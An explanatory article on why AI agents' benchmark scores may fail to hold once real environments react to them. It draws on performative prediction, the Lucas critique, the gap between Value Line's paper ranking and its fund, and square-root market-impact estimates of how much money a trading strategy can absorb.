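# Why AI agents' test scores may not hold when the environment reacts

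## What a fixed test leaves out

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as clicking through a website, running commands, answering a customer or placing an order. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, which reads the latest observation and produces the next action. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it has observed.

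An agent benchmark is a standard test made up of tasks, an environment in which the agent attempts them, and a rule for scoring each attempt. τ-bench, for example, tests customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. Each task includes a customer request, a database of bookings or orders, and company policies that the agent must follow. The agent talks with the customer and edits the database through its tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected final state and awards one point if they match and zero otherwise. The agent's score is the share of tasks that earned a point.

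Such scores predict an agent's real performance only while the real environment behaves like the test. People tend to expect an agent that handles 80 percent of test bookings to handle about the same share of real ones, but real environments contain people, firms and other programs that may change what they do because the agent is there.

### Four places to test an agent

Agents are easiest to test on recorded data. AndroidControl, a test of agents that operate phone apps, compares each step the agent proposes with the step a human expert took. The agent never operates a phone during the test, so the test can't show what would follow from a mistake, or from a good step that differs from the expert's.

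An agent's actions can change a resettable copy of an environment. WebArena provides working websites, and Terminal-Bench provides a real command line. The agent sees the result of each action and can try again, and the testers restore the starting state before the next attempt. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls these copies "online" and recorded data "offline".

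A simulation can also contain characters that respond. The customer in τ-bench is itself a language model playing a part. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, agents that represent consumers search for, question and pay agents that represent restaurants and building contractors. The usefulness of such a test depends on how realistic the characters are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of τ-bench's customer, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The models were too cooperative: they gave all their details at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made an error. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared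 with one another scored 92.7.

The remaining option is a live test, in the real environment with real counterparties. A counterparty is whoever is on the other side of the agent's action, such as a seller, trader, website or opponent. Live tests are expensive and hard to repeat, and the agent's mistakes affect real people.

Dividing test environments into static and reactive shows whether anyone can react to the agent, which the usual division into offline and online does not. In a static environment, the responses do not depend on who the agent is, how much it acts or what it did in earlier episodes. In a reactive environment, other parties change their behaviour because of what the agent does. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) puts simulations and the monitoring of live systems in the same online class, yet a simulated WebArena page looks the same to the ten-thousandth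 copy of an agent as to the first. Even τ-bench, where the agent talks with a simulated customer, is static by this definition, because every new task begins with a customer who has never met the agent. Most agent benchmarks are static too. According to *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), the vast majority consist of fixed sets of tasks that the agent goes through once.

### The gap between test and deployment

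Write J(π; E) for the expected result of policy π in a fixed environment E. A benchmark estimates this number by averaging over its tasks. Deployment gives a different one,

J(π; E(π, n, t)),

in which the environment depends on the policy itself, on the number n of copies at work and on the time t. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers an example in which all of these move. A booking agent passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later it competes with dozens for scarce slots, the market expects faster replies, and the counterparties have adjusted their strategies. The test result was correct for a marketplace that no longer exists.

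Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call the difference the train-test-deploy gap. They argue that the gap should grow with an agent's ability, because the harder an agent exploits regularities in past data, the stronger the incentive it gives others to change those regularities. They support this claim with a formal argument and examples from earlier research, but it is more a prediction than a measurement.

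*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small simulation to show that a model's share of users' questions can depend on when it enters the market. Seven language models answered 500 factual questions, and Qwen3 scored clearly highest. Ten simulated users then chose among the models, shifting their preference towards whichever had answered them correctly. When Qwen3 was present from the start, it received 57.8 percent of the questions in the second half of the run. When it arrived at the halfway point, it received 36.0 percent over the same period, because the users had already formed habits. Ten simulated users cannot stand for a real market, but no one could have worked out either figure from the static ranking.

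A reaction, then, is a change in prices, behaviour or access that the agent's own actions cause, or that many agents cause by acting alike. Reactions come in three main kinds:

- Prices or other terms move, as when a large buyer drives up the price of what it is buying. This limits a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can take on before its own effects use up its profit.
- Counterparties learn. An opponent who studies the agent may find a weakness that ordinary opponents never touched; game theorists call the loss a strategy suffers against the opponent best suited to beat it its exploitability.
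- The other side withdraws access, as when a website blocks the agent or a seller refuses to deal with it.

A friction, unlike a reaction, is a cost or delay that exists even if nobody responds to the agent, such as a fee, the spread between buying and selling prices, or latency. A failed order is a friction if the connection was slow, but a reaction if the seller recognised the agent and turned it away. Investors have long measured the two together as implementation shortfall, which is the result on paper minus the actual result of the same decisions.

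On paper the two are easy to pull apart. Let E₀(t) be the real environment at time t as it would be if nobody responded to the agent. The part of the gap that has nothing to do with reactions is

J(π; E) − J(π; E₀(t)),

and the part that reactions cause is

J(π; E₀(t)) − J(π; E(π, n, t)).

Together they make up the whole gap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the error of a deployed predictive model in the same way and call the split a tautology. Nobody observes E₀(t) once the agent is at work. A trial too small for anyone to notice comes closest to measuring it. The reaction term does not have to be a loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video service that predicts a visitor will like a film and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

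### Other reasons a score may not hold

An agent that tested well may do worse in use even if no one reacts to it, because its published score was too high to begin with. If the test questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model can recall answers it should have worked out. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) describes this contamination as a growing problem for static benchmarks and recommends games, whose positions arise only during play. Evaluators can expose the problem without deploying the model by testing it on new tasks of the same kind.

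Reporting only the best of many versions inflates scores even without a leak. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of an agent on 100 tasks each, and every version has a true success rate of 50 percent. Each score has a standard error of five percentage points. The best of twenty independent scores is on average almost 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, so the developer can expect to report about 59 percent. If the developer runs the winner again on new tasks, it will score 50 percent on average. Investment strategies are especially prone to this problem because people can try thousands of rules on the same price history.

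Ordinary change, such as new software, shifting tastes or a recession, is harder to tell from a reaction because it too appears only with time. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes the same problem in security tests, which go out of date as threats evolve. In the notation above, ordinary change is how the environment varies with t when no agent is deployed. A reaction depends on π or n, so it should be larger where more copies are deployed, or should not affect a different agent that enters the same environment on the same day. If results fall equally for every agent, old or new, common or rare, that suggests ordinary change.

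### The theory behind it

Economists met this problem long before AI agents existed. In the 1960s and 1970s, statistical models of whole economies showed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, called the Phillips curve. Simulations with these models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such simulations could give no useful information about a new policy's effects.

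In Lucas's example, firms produce more than usual only when prices are higher than they expected. As long as average inflation stays the same, so do their expectations, and the data show a dependable link between inflation and output. If the government permanently raises average inflation, firms come to expect it and the extra output disappears, even though the old equation fitted the old data well. The general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is that people choose the decision rules that work best in their circumstances. Those circumstances include policy, so a new policy changes the rules from which the model was built. A good record of short-term forecasts doesn't show that the model will hold under a new policy, because the forecasts were made under the old one. Lucas thought people's responses could still be estimated where the government announces a clear rule and people understand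 it.

Strategic classification applies the same idea to machine learning when people can change the information a program uses to judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils whose parents own many books do better at school. An admissions program could use the number of books, but only until parents learned of this and bought books they didn't read. The paper models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applications, and Contestant then changes the application whenever acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change. Jury's score is the share of decisions that are correct for the original, unaltered application. In the books example, Jury can raise the required number of books by as many as a family would find it worthwhile to buy. The paper gives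 efficient, nearly optimal methods for costs with a simple form, and proves that for arbitrary costs even a good approximation is computationally intractable. Jury also needs to know roughly what changes cost Contestant, and a tester of AI agents often won't know this.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) generalized strategic classification in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed data distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model θ, write it D(θ), and judge each model by its error on the data that results from using it.

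A price forecast shows what this changes. Suppose that grain growers with no forecast to go by count on a price of 80, and that the market price then comes out at 100. A forecaster studies the record and publishes 100. Growers who read it bring more grain to market, and every unit by which the forecast exceeds 80 lowers the price by half a unit:

price = 100 − (forecast − 80) / 2.

After the forecast of 100, the price comes out at 90. The forecaster refits to the new data and publishes 90, and the price is 95. The next forecast, 95, leads to a price of 92.5. Repeating this brings the forecast closer to 93⅓, the only one that comes true after publication. The original 100 was optimal for the data the forecaster had fitted it to, but publishing it changed the data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it stays optimal for the data it causes, as the forecast of 93⅓ does.

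The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a self-consistent public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps, but refitting may not find it. If growers in the example responded three times as strongly, a stable forecast would still exist, at 88, but refitting would swing from 100 to 70 to 115, moving further from 88 each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting settles down when the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is suitably well behaved. Their basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this assumption by letting the environment adjust step by step from its previous state, which is closer to how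 people learn.

A stable policy is not always the best one available. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), which extended the theory from predictions to agents that act, gives an example with two actions, a and b. The reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a and 0.5 + 0.2θ for b, where θ is the share of the time the agent plays a. An agent that always plays b gets 0.5 per step and has no reason, from its own data, to change. An agent that plays a 25% of the time gets 0.45 from a and 0.55 from b, an average of 0.525, which is the highest any policy can reach. A tester who froze the environment under this second agent would see a reward of 0.55 for b and recommend always playing b. Once deployed, the recommended policy would get only 0.5, less than the policy it replaced.

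## Value Line: a stock ranking on paper and in a real fund

In investing, the frozen environment is a record of past prices. Investors can calculate what a strategy would have earned at those prices and compare it with what a real fund earned by trading on it. Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, made this comparison for Value Line's well-known stock ranking and called the difference "implementation shortfall", a term investors still use.

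Value Line, a research company, publishes a weekly survey of about 1,700 US stocks. It uses a secret formula to rank each stock from 1 to 5, with 1 for those it expects to do best over the next 6 to 12 months. On paper, an investor can follow the ranking by holding only stocks ranked 1, each week selling those that lose that rank and buying those that gain it, always at the quoted price and with no trading costs. Value Line also ran a mutual fund, which pools investors' money and trades real shares. The paper portfolio beat the market by far more than the fund did.

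Value Line's stock ranking returned 26.2 percent a year on paper from 1979 to 1991, while the fund returned 16.1 percent (Leinweber, 2002, *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*). At those rates, $1,000 grows in twelve years to about $16,300 on paper and $6,000 in the fund. The gap was wider in the five years to December 2003. An investor following the ranking would have gained nearly 76 percent, or about 12 percent a year, while the fund lost 19 percent, or about 4 percent a year (Opdyke and Kim, 2004, *Winning Stock Picker's Losing Fund*, Wall Street Journal).

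### Measuring the shortfall

Perold defined implementation shortfall for a whole portfolio as the paper profit minus the actual profit. Leinweber credits the investment writer Jack Treynor with the idea, in 1981, and Perold with the name. In the paper portfolio, every trade happens at the moment of decision, usually at the midpoint between the highest price any buyer is offering and the lowest price any seller will take. In the actual portfolio, each trade requires someone willing to take the other side.

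Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 10,000 shares at $50. Only 6,000 of them fill, at an average of $50.40, and the broker charges $60. The price then ends at $52. On paper the manager has made 10,000 × $2 = $20,000. In reality the 6,000 shares have gained $1.60 each, or $9,600, which leaves $9,540 after the fees. The shortfall is $10,460, and it has three parts:

- Execution cost: the 6,000 shares cost 40 cents more than the decision price, or $2,400.
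- Opportunity cost: the 4,000 shares the manager never bought would have gained $2 each, or $8,000.
- Fees: $60.

Cesari, Marzo and Zagaglia (2012), in *Effective Trade Execution*, set out the measure as a formula. For a decision to buy X shares at price P₀, of which x fill at an average price p, with a final price P₁ and fees F, it comes to

shortfall = x(p − P₀) + (X − x)(P₁ − P₀) + F.

Cesari and colleagues also extend the measure to include the cost of delay between a decision and the order's arrival in the market. If the price in the example had risen to $50.10 when the order arrived, the delay would have cost 10 cents on each of the 10,000 shares, or $1,000. Measured from $50.10, the execution cost falls to $1,800 and the opportunity cost to $7,600. The total is still $10,460, but the manager knows that $1,000 of it arose before trading began.

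More than three quarters of the shortfall in this example comes from shares the manager never bought, which the most common way of calculating shortfall would leave out. According to *Transaction costs* (Hasbrouck, 2015), traders now usually calculate the shortfall for each order as the difference between the trade price and a benchmark price, and count fees, delay and unfilled orders separately, if at all.

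Hasbrouck shows how misleading that can be by comparing two ways to buy a stock. A market order buys immediately at the lowest price on offer. A limit order sets a maximum price and fills only if someone sells at that price or lower. If the highest bid is 10 cents below the lowest offer, a buyer pays 5 cents more than the midpoint with a market order and 5 cents less with a limit order at the bid, if it fills. Limit orders therefore look 10 cents cheaper. But they tend to stay unfilled when the price rises, so the buyer misses the stocks that went up.

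In Hasbrouck's numerical example, the selling price starts at $10.00 and moves up or down by a cent each minute with equal probability. A limit order at $9.99 fills on five of eight equally likely paths. On the other three, the buyer pays the closing price, which is $10.01 on two paths and $10.03 on the third. The average over all eight is exactly $10.00, the same as buying immediately, so the limit order appears to save money only if the unfilled paths are left out.

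The opportunity cost of a single order can also be a gain. If the price in the first example had ended at $49, the 4,000 missing shares would have saved the manager $4,000, and the actual portfolio would have lost $1,540 less than the paper one. A single trade is weak evidence about a strategy, and an average over many trades is useful only if it includes the trades that failed. The same subtraction works for an AI agent. Its paper score is calculated as if every intended action succeeds at the observed terms, and its realised score is what remains after frictions and the environment's reactions.

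The measure does not separate frictions from reactions. The extra 40 cents per share could include the ordinary spread, which anyone would have paid, market impact, which is the price movement caused by the manager's own orders, and a rise that would have happened anyway. Leinweber calls true transaction costs "fundamentally immeasurable", because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the trade. Hasbrouck offers two explanations for why prices often move against a large order while a broker is still filling it. Other traders may detect the order and buy ahead of it, or other funds may be watching the same indicators and placing the same trades.

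Even so, the total is easy to measure when an investor records each decision and its price. Leinweber measured it for 13,651 share purchases, worth nearly $2 billion, that a large US pension fund made in 1991. Small trades, which everyone had expected to be cheap, accounted for a disproportionate share of the costs, while large trades handled by expensive brokers cost less than expected. Every order in the sample eventually filled, some as late as 21 trading days after the decision, so the study includes no opportunity cost from unfilled orders.

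### Did the fund follow the ranking?

The Value Line gap is an implementation shortfall only if the fund made the same decisions as the paper portfolio. Two accounts of what the fund bought differ. Leinweber writes that it made the trades the newsletter recommended, after a slight delay to avoid trading ahead of subscribers. Opdyke and Kim report that the fund's managers had in recent years bought stocks ranked as low as No. 3, hoping to find future winners early. The fund had also had at least five lead managers since 1998. Both accounts could be right, since they describe different periods, but Leinweber offers no record of the fund's holdings to show that it followed the newsletter.

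A rough calculation also suggests that trading costs were not the only cause of the gap. CBS News' *The Value Line Enigma* cites an estimate that an investor who held only No. 1 stocks would have a turnover of about 200 percent a year, which means replacing the entire portfolio twice. For trading costs alone to explain Leinweber's gap of 10 percentage points a year, each replacement would have had to cost about 5 percent of the portfolio. The gap of 16 points in the later figures would require 8 percent, and both costs are high for shares that trade every day.

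Delay may have added to the cost in the earlier period. Much of the ranking's advantage comes soon after a stock changes rank, and thousands of subscribers see the change at the same time. Opdyke and Kim quote the chairman of a Chicago firm whose hedge funds try to predict which stocks will rise from No. 2 to No. 1 and buy them first. A fund that waits for the list then pays a price that these traders have already pushed up. That would be a market reaction to the ranking, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains.

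The best evidence on the fund's choices comes from a second fund, opened in June 2003 by First Trust, an independent company that licensed the Value Line name. This fund held only the 100 top-ranked stocks. Its managers downloaded the new list every Friday and updated the fund's holdings during the following week. By September 2004 its holdings had gained 12.4 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for the S&P 500 index of large US companies and 3.1 percent for Value Line's own fund.

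Both funds traded real shares and paid real costs, so most of the 9-point difference between them probably came from which stocks they held. The timing supports this, because Value Line's fund fell behind before it followed the list closely. In March 2004 Value Line put the fund under Jack Dempsey, a programmer who had helped refine the ranking, and he changed its holdings so that about 95 percent were in the No. 1 group. Over roughly the next six months, the fund lost about 2 percent and First Trust's lost about 2.5 percent.

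First Trust's result is weaker evidence that the ranking worked with real money. A lead of 0.8 points over about fifteen months could easily be luck, and during Dempsey's six months both funds trailed the S&P 500, which lost only 0.2 percent. Beating an index also doesn't show that the shortfall was small. Measuring the shortfall would require the paper return of the same 100 stocks over the same months, which Opdyke and Kim do not give.

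Later funds did not match the ranking's record on paper. PowerShares ran an exchange-traded fund that mirrored the newsletter's advice. According to Dummies, the publisher of introductory guides, PowerShares closed it after four years of lacklustre returns. Value Line's own fund lost 0.07 percent a year over the ten years to June 2011, while the S&P 500 gained 2.72 percent a year.

By then the ranking may have stopped working even on paper. CXO Advisory, an investment research service, compared the yearly performance of the No. 1 and No. 5 stocks from 1965 to 2008, using portfolios that changed only once a year. The No. 1 stocks' advantage trended down to roughly zero, and in the last decade of the data they did worse than the No. 5 stocks on average. The decline could have been a reaction, caused by investors acting on a famous ranking, but ordinary change in the stock market could also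 have caused it.

The last decade of CXO Advisory's figures includes the five years in which Value Line reported its gain of nearly 76 percent. Both can be right, since CXO Advisory's figures compare groups of stocks while Value Line's gain is a total return, and Value Line publishes results for both weekly and yearly changes to the portfolio. But a paper record depends on its assumptions, and the version with the best results may require the most trading.

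The case therefore illustrates the problem well, but it is poor evidence of how much results fall when the environment reacts. Some of the gap was a real shortfall, but some of it, probably most in the later years, arose because managers made different decisions.

### Evidence from thousands of funds

One way to avoid the problem is to start from the stocks that funds really held. The economist Russ Wermers found that the stocks in US mutual funds beat the market by 1.3 percent a year, while the funds' returns to investors trailed it by 1 percent. Of the 2.3-point difference, 0.7 points came from cash and other non-stock holdings, and 1.6 from expenses and trading costs. Both returns reflect the managers' own choices, good or bad, and the gap between them is far smaller than Value Line's.

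Patton and Weller (*What You See is Not What You Get*, 2018) asked instead how much of a strategy's paper return funds capture. They studied factors, which are broad characteristics that have been associated with higher stock returns. The value factor favours companies whose share price is low compared with the assets on their books. The momentum factor favours stocks that have risen most over the past year. On paper, an investor earns a factor's return by buying the stocks that score high on it and selling short those that score low, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. The paper return assumes that trading and borrowing shares cost nothing.

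Patton and Weller never needed to see a fund's trades. They used the monthly returns of 4,267 US stock funds from 1970 to 2016, with management fees added back, and of 100 or 269 paper portfolios of stocks. Their method has two steps. The first estimates how strongly each fund or portfolio i moves with each factor k. This exposure, β, comes from fitting

rᵢₜ = αᵢ + Σₖ βᵢₖ fₖₜ + εᵢₜ,

where r is the return in month t above the interest rate on safe government debt, f is the factor's return, α is a constant and ε is what the factors leave unexplained. The second step asks, for every month, how much extra return went with each unit of exposure. If funds with a momentum exposure of 0.5 earn one point more than otherwise similar funds with none, the reward, λ, is two points per unit. Patton and Weller calculated λ separately for the paper portfolios and for the funds. The average difference between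 the two is their estimate of the cost of putting the factor into practice.

With the set of 100 portfolios, the results in percent per year were:

| Factor | On paper | Earned by funds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 6.60 | 6.98 | −0.38 |
| Value | 6.43 | 2.62 | 3.81 |
| Momentum | 8.72 | 1.54 | 7.18 |

Funds earned the return of the market as a whole, which requires little trading. They captured less than half of the value return and less than a fifth of the momentum return, and the amounts they captured were not statistically distinguishable from zero. They fell short of the full return by 2.6 to 4.1 percent a year for value and 7.2 to 7.6 percent for momentum, across both sets of portfolios, with and without an adjustment for how easily investors could trade and borrow at the time.

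The objection to the Value Line case also applies here, because a fund that seems to follow momentum may be doing something else. To check, Patton and Weller looked at the fifth of funds whose returns the factors explained best, at 94 percent on average. These funds earned more, 3.60 percent for value and 4.59 percent for momentum, but still fell short of the 269 paper portfolios by 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points. Departing from the textbook strategy was associated with about half of the average fund's gap, and the rest is harder to attribute to managers departing from it.

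Two other causes are limits on what funds can do. Most mutual funds cannot easily sell short, which accounts for roughly half of the momentum gap and between a fifth and a third of the value gap. Large funds also cannot put much money into the smallest companies, where paper returns are high. Leaving those companies out lowers each factor's paper return by about one percentage point a year. These effects overlap, so adding them together does not explain the whole gap.

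The estimates depend a good deal on method. When Patton and Weller replaced estimated exposures with direct measures of the stocks that funds held, such as the ratio of book value to share price, they no longer found a reliable gap for value. The return to value on paper was not reliable in that test either. In a March 2018 draft, they also matched stocks with funds of similar exposure. The two methods together gave a range of 2.4 to 5.3 percent for value and 2.2 to 8.3 percent for momentum.

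Patton and Weller consider their figures a lower bound, because funds that are good at exploiting a factor tend to take on more of it, which raises the measured reward. Their method works only for strategies that funds have already used, so it can't be used to estimate what a new strategy would cost or how much money could be invested in it. The estimates are also for typical funds, and studies of one large manager's own trades have found much lower costs.

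Other studies have found similar gaps. Research Affiliates' *The Incredible Shrinking Factor Return* (2017) reports that the real return to value from 1991 to 2016 was half the theoretical return or less, and that investors got nothing from momentum. It also finds a large gap for the market as a whole, where Patton and Weller find none. Research Affiliates counts managers' fees among the likely causes, while Patton and Weller leave fees out. *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors* (Johansson, Sabbatucci and Tamoni, 2025) builds versions of the factors from large mutual funds and exchange-traded funds that investors could buy; they could also sell the exchange-traded funds short. These versions returned 2 to 4 percent a year less than the paper ones.

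None of these totals separates frictions from reactions. Patton and Weller's gap combines spreads, market impact and indirect costs, such as holding easily sold shares in case investors withdraw their money. But the smallest funds earned 5 to 6 points a year more from each unit of momentum than the largest did. This hints that reactions matter, because a spread costs a small fund as much per share as a large one, while a large fund's orders move prices further. Costs also rose when more money flowed into the fund industry, which cancelled out the benefit of decades of narrowing spreads.

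## How trading profits fall as more money follows a strategy

The smallest funds in Patton and Weller's data kept more of the momentum return than the largest. This suggests that part of the cost is market impact, the effect of an investor's own orders on prices. Researchers have measured market impact well enough to estimate how much money investors can put into a strategy before it stops being profitable.

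### Why a large order moves the price

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell shares, with the price and quantity of each. Suppose sellers are offering 1,000 shares at $50.00, another 1,000 at $50.01 and 2,000 at $50.02. Someone who wants 100 shares pays $50.00 a share, and the lowest offer stays at $50.00. Someone who wants 4,000 shares at once takes all of these offers, pays an average of $50.0125 a share, and leaves the next buyer facing a higher price.

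The order book usually holds only a small part of what people would be willing to sell at nearby prices. Large investors therefore split an order into many small ones and send them over hours or days, while new offers arrive. Traders call the whole series a metaorder. Each small order still uses up some of the shares on offer, and steady buying gives sellers a reason to ask for higher prices, because the buyer may know something they don't or because the buying seems likely to continue.

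*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) describes how the rest of the market adapts to a trader. If the trader's orders push the price in a predictable way, other traders can profit by anticipating the move. Market makers, firms that quote prices for both buying and selling, change their quotes until the pattern disappears. In this account, the trader's impact is the direct effect of the orders plus other traders' adjustment to them.

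However it comes about, the total follows a simple formula, known as the square-root law:

impact ≈ Yσ√(Q/V).

Impact is the percentage change in price from the start to the end of the metaorder. Q is the size of the metaorder, and V is the stock's total daily trading volume. σ is the daily volatility, or the typical size of the stock's price change over a day, and Y is a constant near one. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) states that the formula holds across types of asset, exchanges and periods, typically for orders of up to about a tenth of a day's volume.

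For a stock with a daily volatility of 2 percent, and with Y equal to 1, an order for 1 percent of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2 percent. An order four times as large moves it twice as far, by 0.4 percent. The first part of an order moves the price most. Going from 9 to 10 percent of volume adds only about 0.03 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the first 1 percent of volume.

The formula doesn't include how long the order takes. Spreading an order over four days instead of one quadruples the volume traded in that time, but it also typically doubles how far prices move, and the two effects cancel because 2σ√(Q/4V) = σ√(Q/V). Bouchaud and colleagues compare two orders of equal size, a slower one that makes up 0.1 percent of all trading while it lasts and a faster one that makes up 1 percent. A common family of models predicts that the faster order moves the price about 3.2 times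 as far. In real data the two have about the same impact, so trading slowly does not by itself reduce impact.

### Tests in Tokyo and on Apple shares

To test the law, researchers need to know which small orders belong to the same trader, and public records don't show this. Most earlier evidence came from the private records of individual funds. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that let them follow each trading account. They counted a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction as one metaorder.

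For each stock with more than 100,000 metaorders, they fitted the formula

impact / σ = c(Q/V)^δ,

where the square-root law says that δ should be one half. The exchange reassigned its account codes in 2015, so they treated the same stock before and after the change as two cases, which gave 2,299 cases in all. The average δ was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071.

Sato and Kanazawa then checked whether the remaining differences between stocks were real. They simulated prices that obeyed the square-root law exactly, using the order times from the real data, and estimated δ in the same way. The simulated average was also 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so sampling error alone would produce nearly all of the variation. Results were similar for the 1,293 most active traders, whose average δ was 0.493. The spread between them was wide, at 0.177, but close to the 0.167 in the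 simulation. The Tokyo data showed no relationship between a stock's δ and how its order sizes or order lengths vary, which contradicts two theories that predict one.

The constant is less settled than the exponent. It averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders, and an investor's costs are proportional to it.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tests the law on Apple shares using a public record that doesn't identify traders. The data cover 178 trading days from December 2024 to August 2025 and about half a billion events on the Nasdaq exchange. Vasaikar divided each day into 30-second intervals and treated each unbroken run of mostly buying or mostly selling as one trader's metaorder. The first 20 days contained 1,012 such runs. With the exponent set to one half, the estimated constant was 0.69. A run probably mixes orders from several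 traders, and earlier research suggests that this roughly doubles the constant, so Vasaikar also gives a corrected value of 0.34.

Vasaikar estimated the exponent from the data at 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. That rules out an impact proportional to order size, but 20 days of data on a single stock are not enough to distinguish an exponent of 0.5 from, say, 0.4. The Apple study suggests that the Tokyo result isn't unique to Tokyo.

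Neither study can fully separate the impact of trades from price movements that would have happened anyway. Good news both makes people buy and raises the price. In the Apple data, prices moved in the direction of the run 86 percent of the time, compared with about half when Vasaikar assigned the directions at random. This confirms that buying and rising prices go together, but they would do so under either explanation. The same doubt applies to the Tokyo traders, who presumably bought when they expected prices to rise.

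Researchers also disagree about why the law holds. Bonart starts from the fact that price changes are very hard to predict from past ones. If that is true whether or not a particular trader is in the market, the trader's own contribution to price changes must also be unpredictable from moment to moment. These contributions then add up like the steps of a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps.

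Bouchaud and colleagues at the investment firm Capital Fund Management object that this explains the size of the price movement but not why a buyer's impact is upward on average. It also seems to require market participants to pick out one trader's orders among thousands of anonymous ones. If participants could learn only from a steady stream of orders, an isolated order should not follow the law. The firm often trades for a few days and then stops for weeks, yet its orders seem to follow the law. Bouchaud and colleagues plan to revisit the question. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) switches off parts of a simulated market and traces the law both to traders splitting their orders and to new offers replacing those already taken.

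Bonart's argument applies to trading that has gone on long enough for others to adjust to it. If Bonart is right, a trading agent's costs in the first weeks of a live test may differ from its costs after other traders have adjusted.

### Calculating a strategy's capacity

The square-root law makes it possible to calculate a simple strategy's capacity. Suppose a strategy picks a stock whose price should rise by a percentage a, the edge, over and above all costs except impact. If the average cost of impact is Yσ√(Q/V) per dollar traded, the profit from an order of Q dollars is

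profit = Q(a − Yσ√(Q/V)).

The strategy breaks even when impact uses up the whole edge, so that Yσ√(Q/V) = a. Solving for Q gives

break-even size = V(a/Yσ)².

The most profitable size is smaller. Every extra dollar earns the edge but also raises the price paid for all the others, and profit peaks where the two effects balance. Setting the derivative of profit with respect to Q to zero gives

a = (3/2)Yσ√(Q/V), so best size = (4/9)V(a/Yσ)².

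At that size impact takes exactly two thirds of the edge, whatever the stock.

Suppose a strategy has an edge of 0.4 percent in a stock with a daily volatility of 2 percent and $50 million in daily trading, and the constant is 1. The break-even size is $50 million × (0.4/2)², or $2 million, and the best size is about $0.89 million. A backtest, which assumes that the strategy can't move prices, would show a profit of 0.4 percent at any size.

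| Amount traded | Profit in backtest | Impact cost | Profit per dollar | Profit after impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $40 | 0.03% | 0.37% | $37 |
| $100,000 | $400 | 0.09% | 0.31% | $311 |
| $500,000 | $2,000 | 0.20% | 0.20% | $1,000 |
| $889,000 | $3,556 | 0.27% | 0.13% | $1,185 |
| $1,500,000 | $6,000 | 0.35% | 0.05% | $804 |
| $2,000,000 | $8,000 | 0.40% | 0 | $0 |
| $4,000,000 | $16,000 | 0.57% | −0.17% | −$6,627 |

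At $10,000, the backtest is nearly right, so the small accounts in AI trading contests reveal little about how an agent would do with large sums. At the most profitable size, the backtest shows three times the real profit. Beyond $2 million, the investor would lose more and more money as the size increased, even though the backtest shows profit still rising.

Setting the constant to 1 is somewhat cautious. The law gives the price movement at the end of the order, but the investor bought most of the shares before the price had moved that far. Bouchaud and colleagues report that the price also follows a square root during the order, and the average of a square-root curve is two thirds of its final height. An average cost with a constant of 1 therefore corresponds to a final impact with a constant of 1.5, which is the average across traders in Tokyo. If the final constant were 1, the break-even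 size would be $4.5 million and the best size $2 million.

An error in estimating the edge is more dangerous, because capacity depends on the square of the edge. Suppose the investor found the strategy by searching through many rules, and the true edge is only 0.2 percent. The break-even size is then $500,000 instead of $2 million. An investor who trades $889,000, the best size under the original estimate, pays 0.27 percent in impact to earn 0.2 percent and loses about $590 each time. The same investor would still make money trading $10,000.

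### Nine copies of the same strategy

Now suppose nine traders each run a copy of the strategy with $100,000, and all buy the same stock at the same time. Sellers in an anonymous market can't easily tell nine small buyers from one large one, so it is reasonable to apply the law to the total of $900,000. Impact then costs 0.27 percent, and each copy earns 0.13 percent, or $132, even though it behaves the same way and picks stocks as well as it would alone. A trader who had tested one copy alone, even with real money, would have expected $311.

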